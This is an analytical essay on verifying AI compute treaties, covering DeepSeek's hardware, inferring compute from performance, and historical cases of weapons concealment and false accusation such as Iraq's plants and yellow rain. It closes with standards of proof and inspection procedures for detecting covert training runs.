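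Officials and journalists later alleged, also without publishing technical evidence, that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H100 and which Nvidia may not sell to China without an American licence. In June 2026 a committee of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the stated grounds were DeepSeek's contributions to China's military and intelligence services. Even a completed listing would therefore not have shown how DeepSeek got its chips.

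Unemployment Labs, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published the first technical evidence on 12 November 2026. Training starts from random numbers, which a chip generates from a value called a seed. The pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and faint traces of the pattern survive in the finished weights. The researchers searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for the ones that best reproduced the traces.

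DeepSeek's V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, as the company had said. Its two V4 models, released in April 2026, matched the Blackwell generation, as did newer models from three other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. With so many combinations, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result departs from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

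The researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time. Its results for the newest models from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese developers matched Hopper, so the method does not always indicate Blackwell. Specially configured AMD hardware could in principle leave a similar trace, but the researchers ruled this out for the smaller V4 model and consider it very unlikely for the others.

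This is much better evidence than an unnamed official's statement, because anyone with the published weights can repeat the analysis. But *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) points out that the finding rests on one inferred number, which describes the hardware that created the starting weights. DeepSeek probably trained the models on the same chips, but the traces do not prove it, or show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law.

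Chinese firms could get access to restricted chips without smuggling them. In June 2026 American officials worried that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026). Firms could also have rented chips abroad until the United States announced rules against it on 16 November. Smuggling is plausible too. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, but we can't tell from a national total how many DeepSeek has.

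The result for V3 doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used H800s, as it says, or banned H100s, because H800s, H100s and H200s all leave the same fingerprint. DeepSeek's total stock of chips and its spending on the research behind V3 are also still unknown. The Blackwell finding doesn't answer these questions, because it concerns models released 16 months later.

### Inferring compute from performance

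People who inferred a hidden cluster from DeepSeek's strong models assumed that capability reveals compute. Kaplan's article has some of the clearest evidence against this. It compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. These are the figures for four OpenAI models:

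| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored below o3. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

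Reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially with little extra computing. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 took less than 10% more computing than GPT-4o, yet o1 raised the score from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. An outsider who attributed these gains to scaled-up pretraining would have wrongly inferred an enormous training run.

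Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can mislead estimators in the same way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computing used to train the teacher. *The Nvidia Scandal Is Only Half the Story of China's AI Workarounds* (Wright, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Chinese developers have become increasingly creative in distilling American models. If a Chinese model did well because it was distilled from an American one, much of the computing behind its abilities would have taken place in the United States.

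In each of these cases an estimate based on performance comes out too high. The size of the error is easy to state if a model's capability depends on its effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

If methods have become three times as efficient and an outsider assumes the old efficiency, the estimate will be three times too high. The error grows with the age of the models used for comparison. It is also larger for developers with unusually good methods, so the most innovative laboratory is likely to look the most suspicious.

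Estimates can also be too low. Epoch AI's standard count leaves out the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Outsiders can also infer little from released models about those a company keeps to itself. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Outsiders knew this only because Kaplan published the scores.

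A developer that wanted to hide a training run would be unlikely to release the resulting model, so outsiders would have no performance to judge. They can therefore estimate compute from capability mostly for developers that publish their models, and those estimates tend to be too high. A surprisingly strong model is a reason to ask how its developer trained it. Treating it as evidence of hidden chips requires estimating how often better methods alone would have produced the same result, and in 2026 better methods often did.

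## Concealment, cover stories and ordinary secrecy

A state that wants to hide a weapons programme can keep outsiders from seeing it, which intelligence analysts call denial, or make it look like something else, which they call deception. Most programmes have used both. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, for example, the KGB took the hospital records and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Investigators of AI face an extra difficulty because companies that have broken no rule also keep their sites, customers and plans to themselves.

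### Iraq's animal-feed plant and its vaccine plant

Iraq made most of its biological agents at Al Hakam, in the desert west of Baghdad. Foreign companies had largely built its chemical weapons complex, and their presence had exposed the complex's purpose. According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), Iraq therefore kept foreign contractors away from Al Hakam. During the 1991 war, coalition aircraft bombed a baby milk factory that their governments suspected of weapons work, but left Al Hakam alone because nobody had identified it as a weapons site.

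After the war, Iraq declared the site to the United Nations as a civilian plant. UNSCOM's inspectors first visited in September 1991, and samples from the equipment tested negative. According to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, their report described an unfinished plant for making protein, mainly for animal feed, and recommended monitoring it.

The inspectors doubted Iraq's account from the start because air-defence units surrounded the site, some buildings looked like bunkers, Iraq had built the plant in a hurry, and making animal feed there made little economic sense. But they assumed the plant's safety containment was too poor for work with dangerous organisms, which counted in Iraq's favour. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that Nasir Hindawi, who had led the weapons programme, later said he had orders to call the plant peaceful but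 that "the inspectors were not fooled". Their suspicion was not proof, and Iraq kept to its story until the purchase records undermined it.

Iraq hid two other sites more successfully. In 1990 it took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, which a foreign company had built for lawful use, and an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah, and made biological agents at both. Inspectors who visited the vaccine plant between 1991 and 1995 recognised that it could make biological agents, but judged it legitimate because they saw no changes to its original design. They did not know that the agricultural centre was involved. They learned that Iraq had made agents at both sites only when Iraq told them in August 1995.

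At Al Hakam, Iraq had to invent a business and defend claims about feed, equipment and markets that inspectors could check. It had much less to invent at the vaccine plant, which really had made vaccines.

Foreign intelligence was little help to the inspectors. Governments sent UNSCOM the locations of suspected weapons sites, some of them supposedly underground. UNMOVIC reports that none of the sites inspectors visited on this advice had been part of the programme, and that the lists omitted the three real production sites. UN inspectors also oversaw the destruction of dozens of empty bombs in October 1991 without realising that Iraq had made them for biological agents.

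When one story failed, Iraq replaced it with a slightly larger admission. UNSCOM reported to the United Nations in October 1995 that Iraq had usually volunteered new information about its missiles only when inspectors clearly had it from another source. Iraq's admissions therefore mostly reflected what the inspectors already knew and gave little indication of what they had missed.

### Biopreparat's real business

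Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that Pasechnik and Alibek exposed, had a cover more like the vaccine plant's than Al Hakam's. According to FAS's *Biopreparat*, it ran about forty research and production sites, and roughly half its staff worked on new weapons while the other half worked on cures and antidotes. By the 1980s it was responsible for most Soviet biotechnology production. A foreign scientist who dealt with Biopreparat could therefore have seen much genuine medical work.

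The division between a civilian organisation and a military one also limited what defectors could reveal. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. Some of what historians know about the planning comes from remarks that military scientists made to Biopreparat colleagues while working or relaxing with them. The official documents from the time remain secret.

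Soviet leaders had kept their biological weapons programme secret for decades. In a 1938 speech reported by Western newspapers, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a biological attack in kind. Civilian leaders considered this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that the Soviet Union worked only on defences. Western intelligence agencies still learned very little about the programme between the wars. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had been offensive, but Zilinskas writes that under Vladimir Putin senior officials have gone back to calling it defensive.

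### Vaynman and Volpe's two questions

Some technologies provide much better cover than others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who puts biotechnology in the "dead zone" for arms control, published a theory of this in 2023, based on two properties of a technology.

They call the first property distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions go through the same development, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration tends to rise as a technology becomes cheaper and people find more uses for it.

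States need close inspections to catch cheating when a technology has low distinguishability, but these inspections are risky if the technology is also highly integrated, because inspectors will see a great deal unrelated to the treaty. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors sent by the Soviet Union would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They did not raise any wider danger to the country's defences, since a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft.

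Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies and compared the agreements that states had reached about them:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits that states could check by satellite | Warships and aircraft: limits that states checked from outside or with restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since the 1950s, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

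Military and civilian programmes can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s the military had put its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on missile limits.

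Biotechnology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The organisms are microscopic, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and Al Dawrah shows how quickly a plant can change its purpose. The industry also supplies medicine, farming and food, so inspectors would see many companies' trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as the only agreement in the dead zone, where both problems are present, and consider it flawed because states cannot verify it.

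Chemistry is an awkward case for the theory because the chemical industry is also part of everyday life, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical technology as having few uses because armies used chemical weapons only for narrow purposes. Armies used biological weapons only for narrow purposes too, so the line between the two technologies depends partly on judgement. The treaty also shows that states can negotiate inspections that protect trade secrets, which the industry insisted on.

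### Where AI training falls

The 2023 study did not classify AI, because it left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe extended the theory to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They put AI in the dead zone because the same algorithms can manage deliveries or coordinate drones, and inspectors could probably tell the difference only by examining algorithms and training data that states and companies want to protect. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial competition to keep major advances fairly public, but warn that this visible activity could be a cover for military work.

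Their argument is strongest against rules that ban military uses of AI, and weaker against a limit on training compute, which applies whatever a model is for. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes that frontier computing "sits uneasily between" missiles and biology. A large cluster is easier to monitor than a fermenter. But to confirm the size of a run, inspectors might need to know how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. That information could also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing and which sites do national security work.

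The dead zone therefore probably covers what a known large data centre is doing, but not whether one exists.

Daley fears a cycle in which a state worried about spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves its rival with more doubt, and the rival then demands more access. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because AI that can detect cheating can also extract secrets from the same data. Daley proposes that designers separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work between hostile states.

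Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI by agreeing that it must use separate hardware, isolated networks or special markings. The missile example suggests that such choices can matter, since neither side had moved its missiles into silos to help inspectors. But a state that wanted to hide a military project would have good reason to leave the markings off.

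### What AI studies conclude about deliberate hiding

Without concealment, outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Koopmanschap and Barten are much less confident that outsiders would find a site whose operator is trying to hide it. They could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They rated satellite images, aerial photographs and power records as less effective against concealment at both 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

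They stress that their uncertainty is wide, and public information does not show how much intelligence agencies could find by combining methods. Their conclusion describes the limits of a search and does not estimate how likely it is that anyone has built such a facility.

Like Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues expect that spreading a training run over many sites would make it harder to detect, but they think whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still expose it.

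Concealment can also happen inside a known building. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that data centres have no hidden rooms, much as the nuclear agency's inspectors check that a plant matches its declared design. This would help find a secret cluster behind a wall but would do little to detect a forbidden training run on declared chips, just as UNSCOM's inspectors had found nothing wrong with the design of the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah.

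People who cite the 100,000 figure in a debate about an AI treaty can draw opposite conclusions from the same study, depending on whether they emphasise "could not rule out" or "difficult". Daley describes a precedent from the argument over banning nuclear tests. Scientists knew that a country could, at least in principle, muffle an underground explosion, but the evidence did not settle how much that risk mattered. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that would favour a cheater and treated any remaining risk as unacceptable. Supporters pointed out how hard muffling would be and what a country would lose if it were caught.

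### Secrecy with ordinary causes

Most secrecy around data centres has nothing to do with covert training. A company may keep a site quiet while it buys land, to hide its plans from competitors, or because it expects local opposition to the noise and the demand for water and power. Epoch AI's analysts had to search a county to find Amazon's site in Mississippi, but it was not a covert project.

404 Media points out that American states and counties have different rules about what construction information they make public. A site may have no public records because its county publishes little. Its tenant may also be secret because cloud companies often promise their customers confidentiality.

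A government that is breaking no agreement might still hide a data centre to protect it from missiles and saboteurs. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists concealment among the ways a state could protect its AI industry from a rival's attack. Being open about the data centre might calm a rival, but would also help that rival choose targets.

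Secrecy alone is weak evidence of a covert project. Suppose a country has 1,000 large data centres, two of which run covert projects. Both keep their tenants secret, but so do 400 of the other 998. An investigator who picks a secretive site at random has a 1 in 201 chance of finding a covert project. That is more than double the 1 in 500 chance for a site picked from all 1,000, but 400 of the 402 secretive sites have no covert project.

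A false explanation is usually better evidence than silence, because an investigator can test it, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth medium. But companies also make misleading statements for ordinary reasons. Khazna announced more progress at Ajman than satellite images showed, and xAI's permit application in Memphis left out 20 turbines, though neither company was hiding a training run.

A sudden change in behaviour may be stronger evidence than long-standing secrecy, as it was when fission papers stopped appearing. An unannounced data centre would be more surprising from a company that had publicised all its others than from one that never discusses its sites. Even then, the company might only have signed a customer who insisted on privacy.

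Companies could clear up many such cases by showing inspectors their contracts in confidence. The precedent from biotechnology is discouraging, because disputes over commercial confidentiality helped defeat the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Cloud companies would have to disclose their customers' secrets as well as their own.

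## How much proof an accusation needs, and the cost of a false one

A government that suspects a covert programme has to decide when its evidence is good enough to accuse someone in public, and what else that evidence justifies. In 1981 the United States made a public accusation over reports that Soviet allies were spraying poison on villages in South-East Asia. Most outside scientists who examined the evidence concluded that the accusation was wrong.

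### Yellow rain

After communist forces won the war in Laos in 1975, they attacked the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight them. Hmong refugees in Thailand described aircraft releasing coloured smoke or a sticky yellow liquid that fell like rain. They said these substances made people vomit blood and often killed them. Resistance fighters in Cambodia and Afghanistan told similar stories. By the end of 1981, the reports from Laos alone totalled 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths, according to Tucker's *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (2001).

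American specialists could not match the symptoms to any known chemical weapon. In July 1981 an Army toxicologist, Sharon Watson, noticed that the symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins produced by moulds that grow on grain. On 13 September Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had found "physical evidence" of these toxins and accused the Soviet Union of supplying them. The Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins, so Haig was alleging a serious breach of the treaty about two months after Watson proposed the idea.

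The government had three main kinds of evidence. Refugees and soldiers said they had seen attacks. Some handed over leaves and stones with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes in some of these samples, and in blood and urine from people who said they were victims.

Matthew Meselson, who led the Sverdlovsk study, and Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist in chemical weapons, reviewed this evidence after the government had declassified much of it. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) rejects all three kinds of evidence. Meselson and Robinson had criticised the charge for more than twenty years, so they were not neutral, but much of what they cite comes from the government's own telegrams and laboratories.

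In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined a yellow sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples, and all of them were mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the weapon's makers had added pollen to carry the toxins into people's lungs, and Watson called it a "very clever, clever mixture".

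Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in South-East Asia. No two spots had the same mixture of pollen, even on one leaf, which would be odd for a product made in a Soviet factory. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognised the spots from their description as bee droppings.

At the time, entomologists did not know whether Asian honeybees defecated together in flight. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague saw them do it near Chiang Mai. The bees flew too high to be seen easily, and in a few minutes they covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. When investigators showed Hmong refugees bee droppings on leaves, some identified them as the poison. Villagers in China's Jiangsu province had made the same mistake in 1976, until scientists from Nanjing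 University examined the spots.

Bees could explain the spots but not the toxins. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either. The Army laboratory and Porton Down tested portions of the sample in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported the most toxin, and neither could confirm the result. The Minnesota laboratory had worked for years with larger amounts of the same toxins, so traces left on its equipment might have contaminated the samples.

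Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before the other laboratories tested for them. Tucker reports that a US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. But this finding also undermines the original result, because the Minnesota laboratory received its strongest sample seven months after the alleged attack.

The interviews were unreliable too. In 1979 Army interpreters selected only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. The questionnaire began by asking about their health before "this incident", which assumed there had been one. From late 1983 a joint State and Defense Department team went back to some of the witnesses and compared their accounts with their neighbours'.

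One man had said earlier that he had seen six people die "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have seen this while fighting in a distant jungle, he said others had told him about it. A resistance leader said he had never seen an attack, though he had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened. In November 1985 the team reported that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion.

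The government never published that finding. Meanwhile, the president's reports to Congress on Soviet treaty violations repeated the charge from 1984 to 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987, *Yellow Rain*).

### What is still in dispute

The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, according to *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021) by ADST, an oral-history association for American diplomats. The UN's group of experts reported in 1982 that it could not prove the allegations, but also could not disregard circumstantial evidence that someone had used a toxic chemical in some cases. ADST overstates this result when it writes that the UN found the charges false.

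Tucker lists several questions that the bee explanation leaves open. Honeybees had always flown over South-East Asia, yet refugees reported yellow rain only where communist forces were fighting rebels. The number of reported lethal attacks also fell sharply in 1983, which American officials attributed to diplomatic pressure. Meselson answered that reports would also have fallen if there had been no attacks and interviewers had become less credulous. Tucker thinks the Vietnamese and their Laotian allies may have used some other chemical, perhaps an unidentified agent meant to incapacitate. Meselson and Robinson accept that soldiers may have used tear gas and other riot-control agents.

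*Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (Katz and Singer, 2007) is the most systematic defence of the charge. Rebecca Katz was then a consultant to the State Department's office for biological weapons. She and Singer examined 8,529 pages of declassified documents, interviewed 48 people and recorded 766 alleged attacks between 1975 and 1985. They divided the evidence into twelve blocks and rated each one for reliability and for how strongly it supported three explanations: deliberate attacks, natural causes and invented reports. Deliberate attacks averaged 7.6 out of ten, natural causes 5.4 and invented reports 3.

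Katz and Singer concluded that someone had used lethal chemicals or toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but they could not say which agents or who was responsible. So even the strongest published defence of the accusation does not support Haig's claim that the Soviet Union supplied trichothecenes.

Their scoring treats the attack data, the medical records and the interviews as separate blocks, but much of what they contain comes from the same refugees. Averaging the blocks' scores therefore also counts the same witnesses more than once. Katz and Singer tested the method on Sverdlovsk, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of the television series *Law and Order*, and it picked the right explanation each time. But the right answers were already known, and Katz and Singer concede that an analyst's bias can greatly affect the scores.

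The two sides disagree about whether the control samples tested positive. Katz and Singer say that laboratories analysed samples from 146 alleged victims, that 26 tested positive, and that every control sample, taken from people who had not reported an attack, was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report by an Army intelligence official that lists 146 people as controls, 24 of them positive. The matching totals suggest that the two sides may be classifying some of the same people differently. If the controls did test positive, the toxin results are almost no evidence of attacks. Nobody can retest the samples, because they no longer exist.

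### The Korean War charges

Some false accusations are deliberate. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of using germ weapons in the Korean War, briefly in 1951 and then in a large campaign from February 1952. Millions of people joined demonstrations in Europe. The United States asked for an International Red Cross investigation, and the World Health Organization offered three times to investigate, but China and North Korea refused. According to Leitenberg's *Soviet, Chinese, and North Korean False Allegations of Biological Weapons Use*, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong in May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, that the accusations "were fictitious". The Cold War International History Project published this message in 1998, but it had only a typed version of a handwritten copy, so defenders of the charges could dispute its authenticity. Russian archives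 began to release the documents themselves in 2015. Wu Zhili, who had run the Chinese army's health service in Korea, also described in a posthumous memoir how people had fabricated the evidence in the field. China and North Korea still officially maintain the accusation.

### A fairly good test and many innocent sites

An investigator looking for a covert training run would probably start with many sites, nearly all of them innocent. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a site is guilty once a test has flagged it:

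P(covert if flagged) = P(flagged if covert) × P(covert) ÷ P(flagged)

The last term, P(flagged), includes every site the test flags, correctly or by mistake. Suppose a country has 10,000 innocent sites and 10 that hide covert runs, and a test flags 90% of the covert sites and 5% of the innocent ones. These numbers are invented, but such a test would be better than most of the indirect evidence available for AI. It would flag 9 covert sites and 500 innocent ones, so the probability that a flagged site is covert would be 9 in 509, or less than 2%.

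The test is still useful, because it raises the probability that a flagged site is covert from one in a thousand to nearly one in fifty. A second, equally accurate test that was fully independent of the first would leave about 8 covert sites and 25 innocent ones, so roughly one in four of the remaining sites would be covert. After a third such test, about 85% would be.

Adding a second test works only if the two tests make independent mistakes. If both flag a site because it is large and secretive, the same 500 innocent sites are still under suspicion after the second test.

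The base rate is also the number investigators are least likely to know. In the study of 44 suspected bioweapons states, just over half had a programme or probably did. But people already had some reason to suspect those states, and the proportion would be far lower among all countries with a pharmaceutical industry. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, because no one has publicly confirmed a covert training run of the kind a treaty would ban.

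The yellow rain investigators interviewed only people who said they had seen attacks, which effectively removed the innocent cases from their sample. This made the proportion of positive reports look high, whether or not any attacks had happened.

### How governments word what they believe

American intelligence agencies separate how likely something is from how good the evidence for it is. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2007, after the failure over Iraq. A 2015 revision attached numbers to the words:

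| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement, and may be low, moderate or high. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or low confidence that it is likely. The directive tells analysts not to state a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse them.

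The distinction matters when a site has been identified by one weak source. "Likely, with low confidence" means that the analyst leans towards guilt but could change their mind after a single new report. A minister who hears only "likely" may act as if the question were nearly settled. Tucker warns that policymakers tend to ignore the qualifications in intelligence reports and give the findings more weight than they deserve.

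Public accusations usually don't give a numerical level of confidence. The State Department's 2025 compliance report states that the United States "assesses" that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the Convention. It is more guarded about China and Iran, describing activities or intentions that cause concern. These differences in wording help a careful reader, but "assesses" covers a wide range of certainty. The public version also contains too little evidence for outsiders to test the findings. The Reagan administration similarly asked people to trust secret evidence about yellow rain.

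Since 1987, any UN member state has been able to ask the Secretary-General for an independent investigation of an alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The UN has no standing team for this and calls on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. So far it has used this procedure only for allegations about chemical weapons. In Syria in 2013, its team reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had struck suburbs of Damascus. The team's mandate did not allow it to say who had fired them.

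The Secretary-General's mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so it could not have investigated Biopreparat. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another member of developing weapons can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation; three members voted against it and ten abstained.

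Neither route would work well for AI training. A covert run leaves no victims, blast sites or spent munitions for a team to examine, and the finished model can be copied before anyone files a complaint. An AI investigation would have to establish what someone was developing, which the UN mechanism doesn't cover.

Tucker proposes matching the standard of proof to the purpose of the accusation. A government that wants to express concern or justify an inspection might need only a "preponderance of evidence", meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. One that wants others to impose sanctions should come close to the standard of a criminal trial. He adds that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of careful methods, and that a government should not act if the doubt comes from careless work, even if the allegation is just as likely to be true.

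Douglas Feith, a Reagan administration official, objected that "the world is not a courtroom". He thought the evidence for yellow rain was too weak to convict anyone, but good enough to publicly express concern, which might save lives. His argument would have been stronger if Haig had only expressed concern. Haig named the toxins, the supplier and the users, and the government was then slow to look for evidence that it was wrong.

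### Three inspections or seven

Some doubt remains however carefully investigators work, so governments also have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the Americans asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate and how much spying it would risk, rather than the result of technical calculations.

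The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap between three and seven inspections only partly explains why the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

A limit on training compute would raise the same sort of question. Negotiators would have to decide how large a hidden run the verification system must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every run above a certain size in advance, which would warn each side of the other's progress without capping it. He expects opponents of even this agreement to exploit any remaining uncertainty, as opponents of the test ban did.

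Daley proposes that both sides test detection methods together before they take fixed positions, and that they publish the range of uncertainty while protecting the details. Seismologists from many countries did something similar for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from nuclear policy, warn AI specialists against planning around the worst case. They accept that governments find it harder to dismiss extreme scenarios when a technology could do enormous harm, which is why fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning. But they argue that uncertainty about a rival's abilities can lead a government to make harmful choices, as the United States did over Iraq in 2003.

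Panda and McKeon also distinguish checks on civilian nuclear material from arms control between rivals, two tasks that writers on AI often mix up. A state that refuses the International Atomic Energy Agency's civilian checks is already in breach, so much of the burden of proof falls on the state being inspected. In arms control, each side compares what it sees with what the treaty allows, so more of the burden falls on the accuser.

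### The argument from high stakes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the view that AI is too dangerous for ordinary standards of proof. It notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argues that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

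Decision theory gives the argument a simple form. Acting on a suspicion makes sense when its probability is higher than

cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of missing a real one)

If missing a covert run and accusing an innocent party were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, which matches the "preponderance of evidence" standard. If missing a covert run were 99 times as bad, the threshold would fall to 1%. A single flag would then be enough to act against each of the 509 sites in the invented example, 500 of which are innocent.

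The formula shows where the two sides disagree. People who expect superintelligence to cause extinction assign an enormous cost to missing a run. But the 10% figure is a judgement about advanced AI in general. A particular hidden cluster would carry that risk only if it existed, it was big enough to produce a dangerous model, and its operators succeeded before others found them. Multiplying by the probabilities of these conditions could greatly reduce the expected cost of missing one site.

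The harm done by a false accusation also depends on what the accuser does. An unnecessary inspection wastes time and may expose some secrets. An unnecessary attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a war, which might be as bad as the danger the attack was meant to prevent. High stakes are therefore a good reason to inspect on weak evidence, but a much poorer reason to attack.

### Inspection on suspicion

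Under the draft treaty, member countries' intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips by combining purchase records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, whistleblowers and other sources. They could also use challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects a particular site. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

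The draft also makes accusations easier to prove by banning anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors who found 500 undeclared chips would not have to prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model on them, because keeping the chips there would itself be a breach. There would be much less to argue about over intent and ordinary secrecy.

But the limit is so low that it would be hard to enforce by outside observation. Koopmanschap and Barten found that even a site with 100 H100-equivalents looks like many mid-sized businesses. Sixteen chips would cost about half a million dollars and fit in an ordinary office building. Investigators would have to start from sales records or informants, because a search based on buildings or electricity would produce mostly false alarms.

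Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of violating the treaty. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. The accuser therefore doesn't have to prove its case first, but it risks public rejection if its request is abusive.

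No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, although governments have accused one another of breaches. If an inspection found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and might have revealed its sources, and the accused could claim that the inspectors had cleared it. Members of an AI agreement would probably be just as reluctant unless inspections were routine. If inspectors visited some randomly chosen sites every year, being chosen would not imply guilt, and a visit prompted by suspicion would attract less attention.

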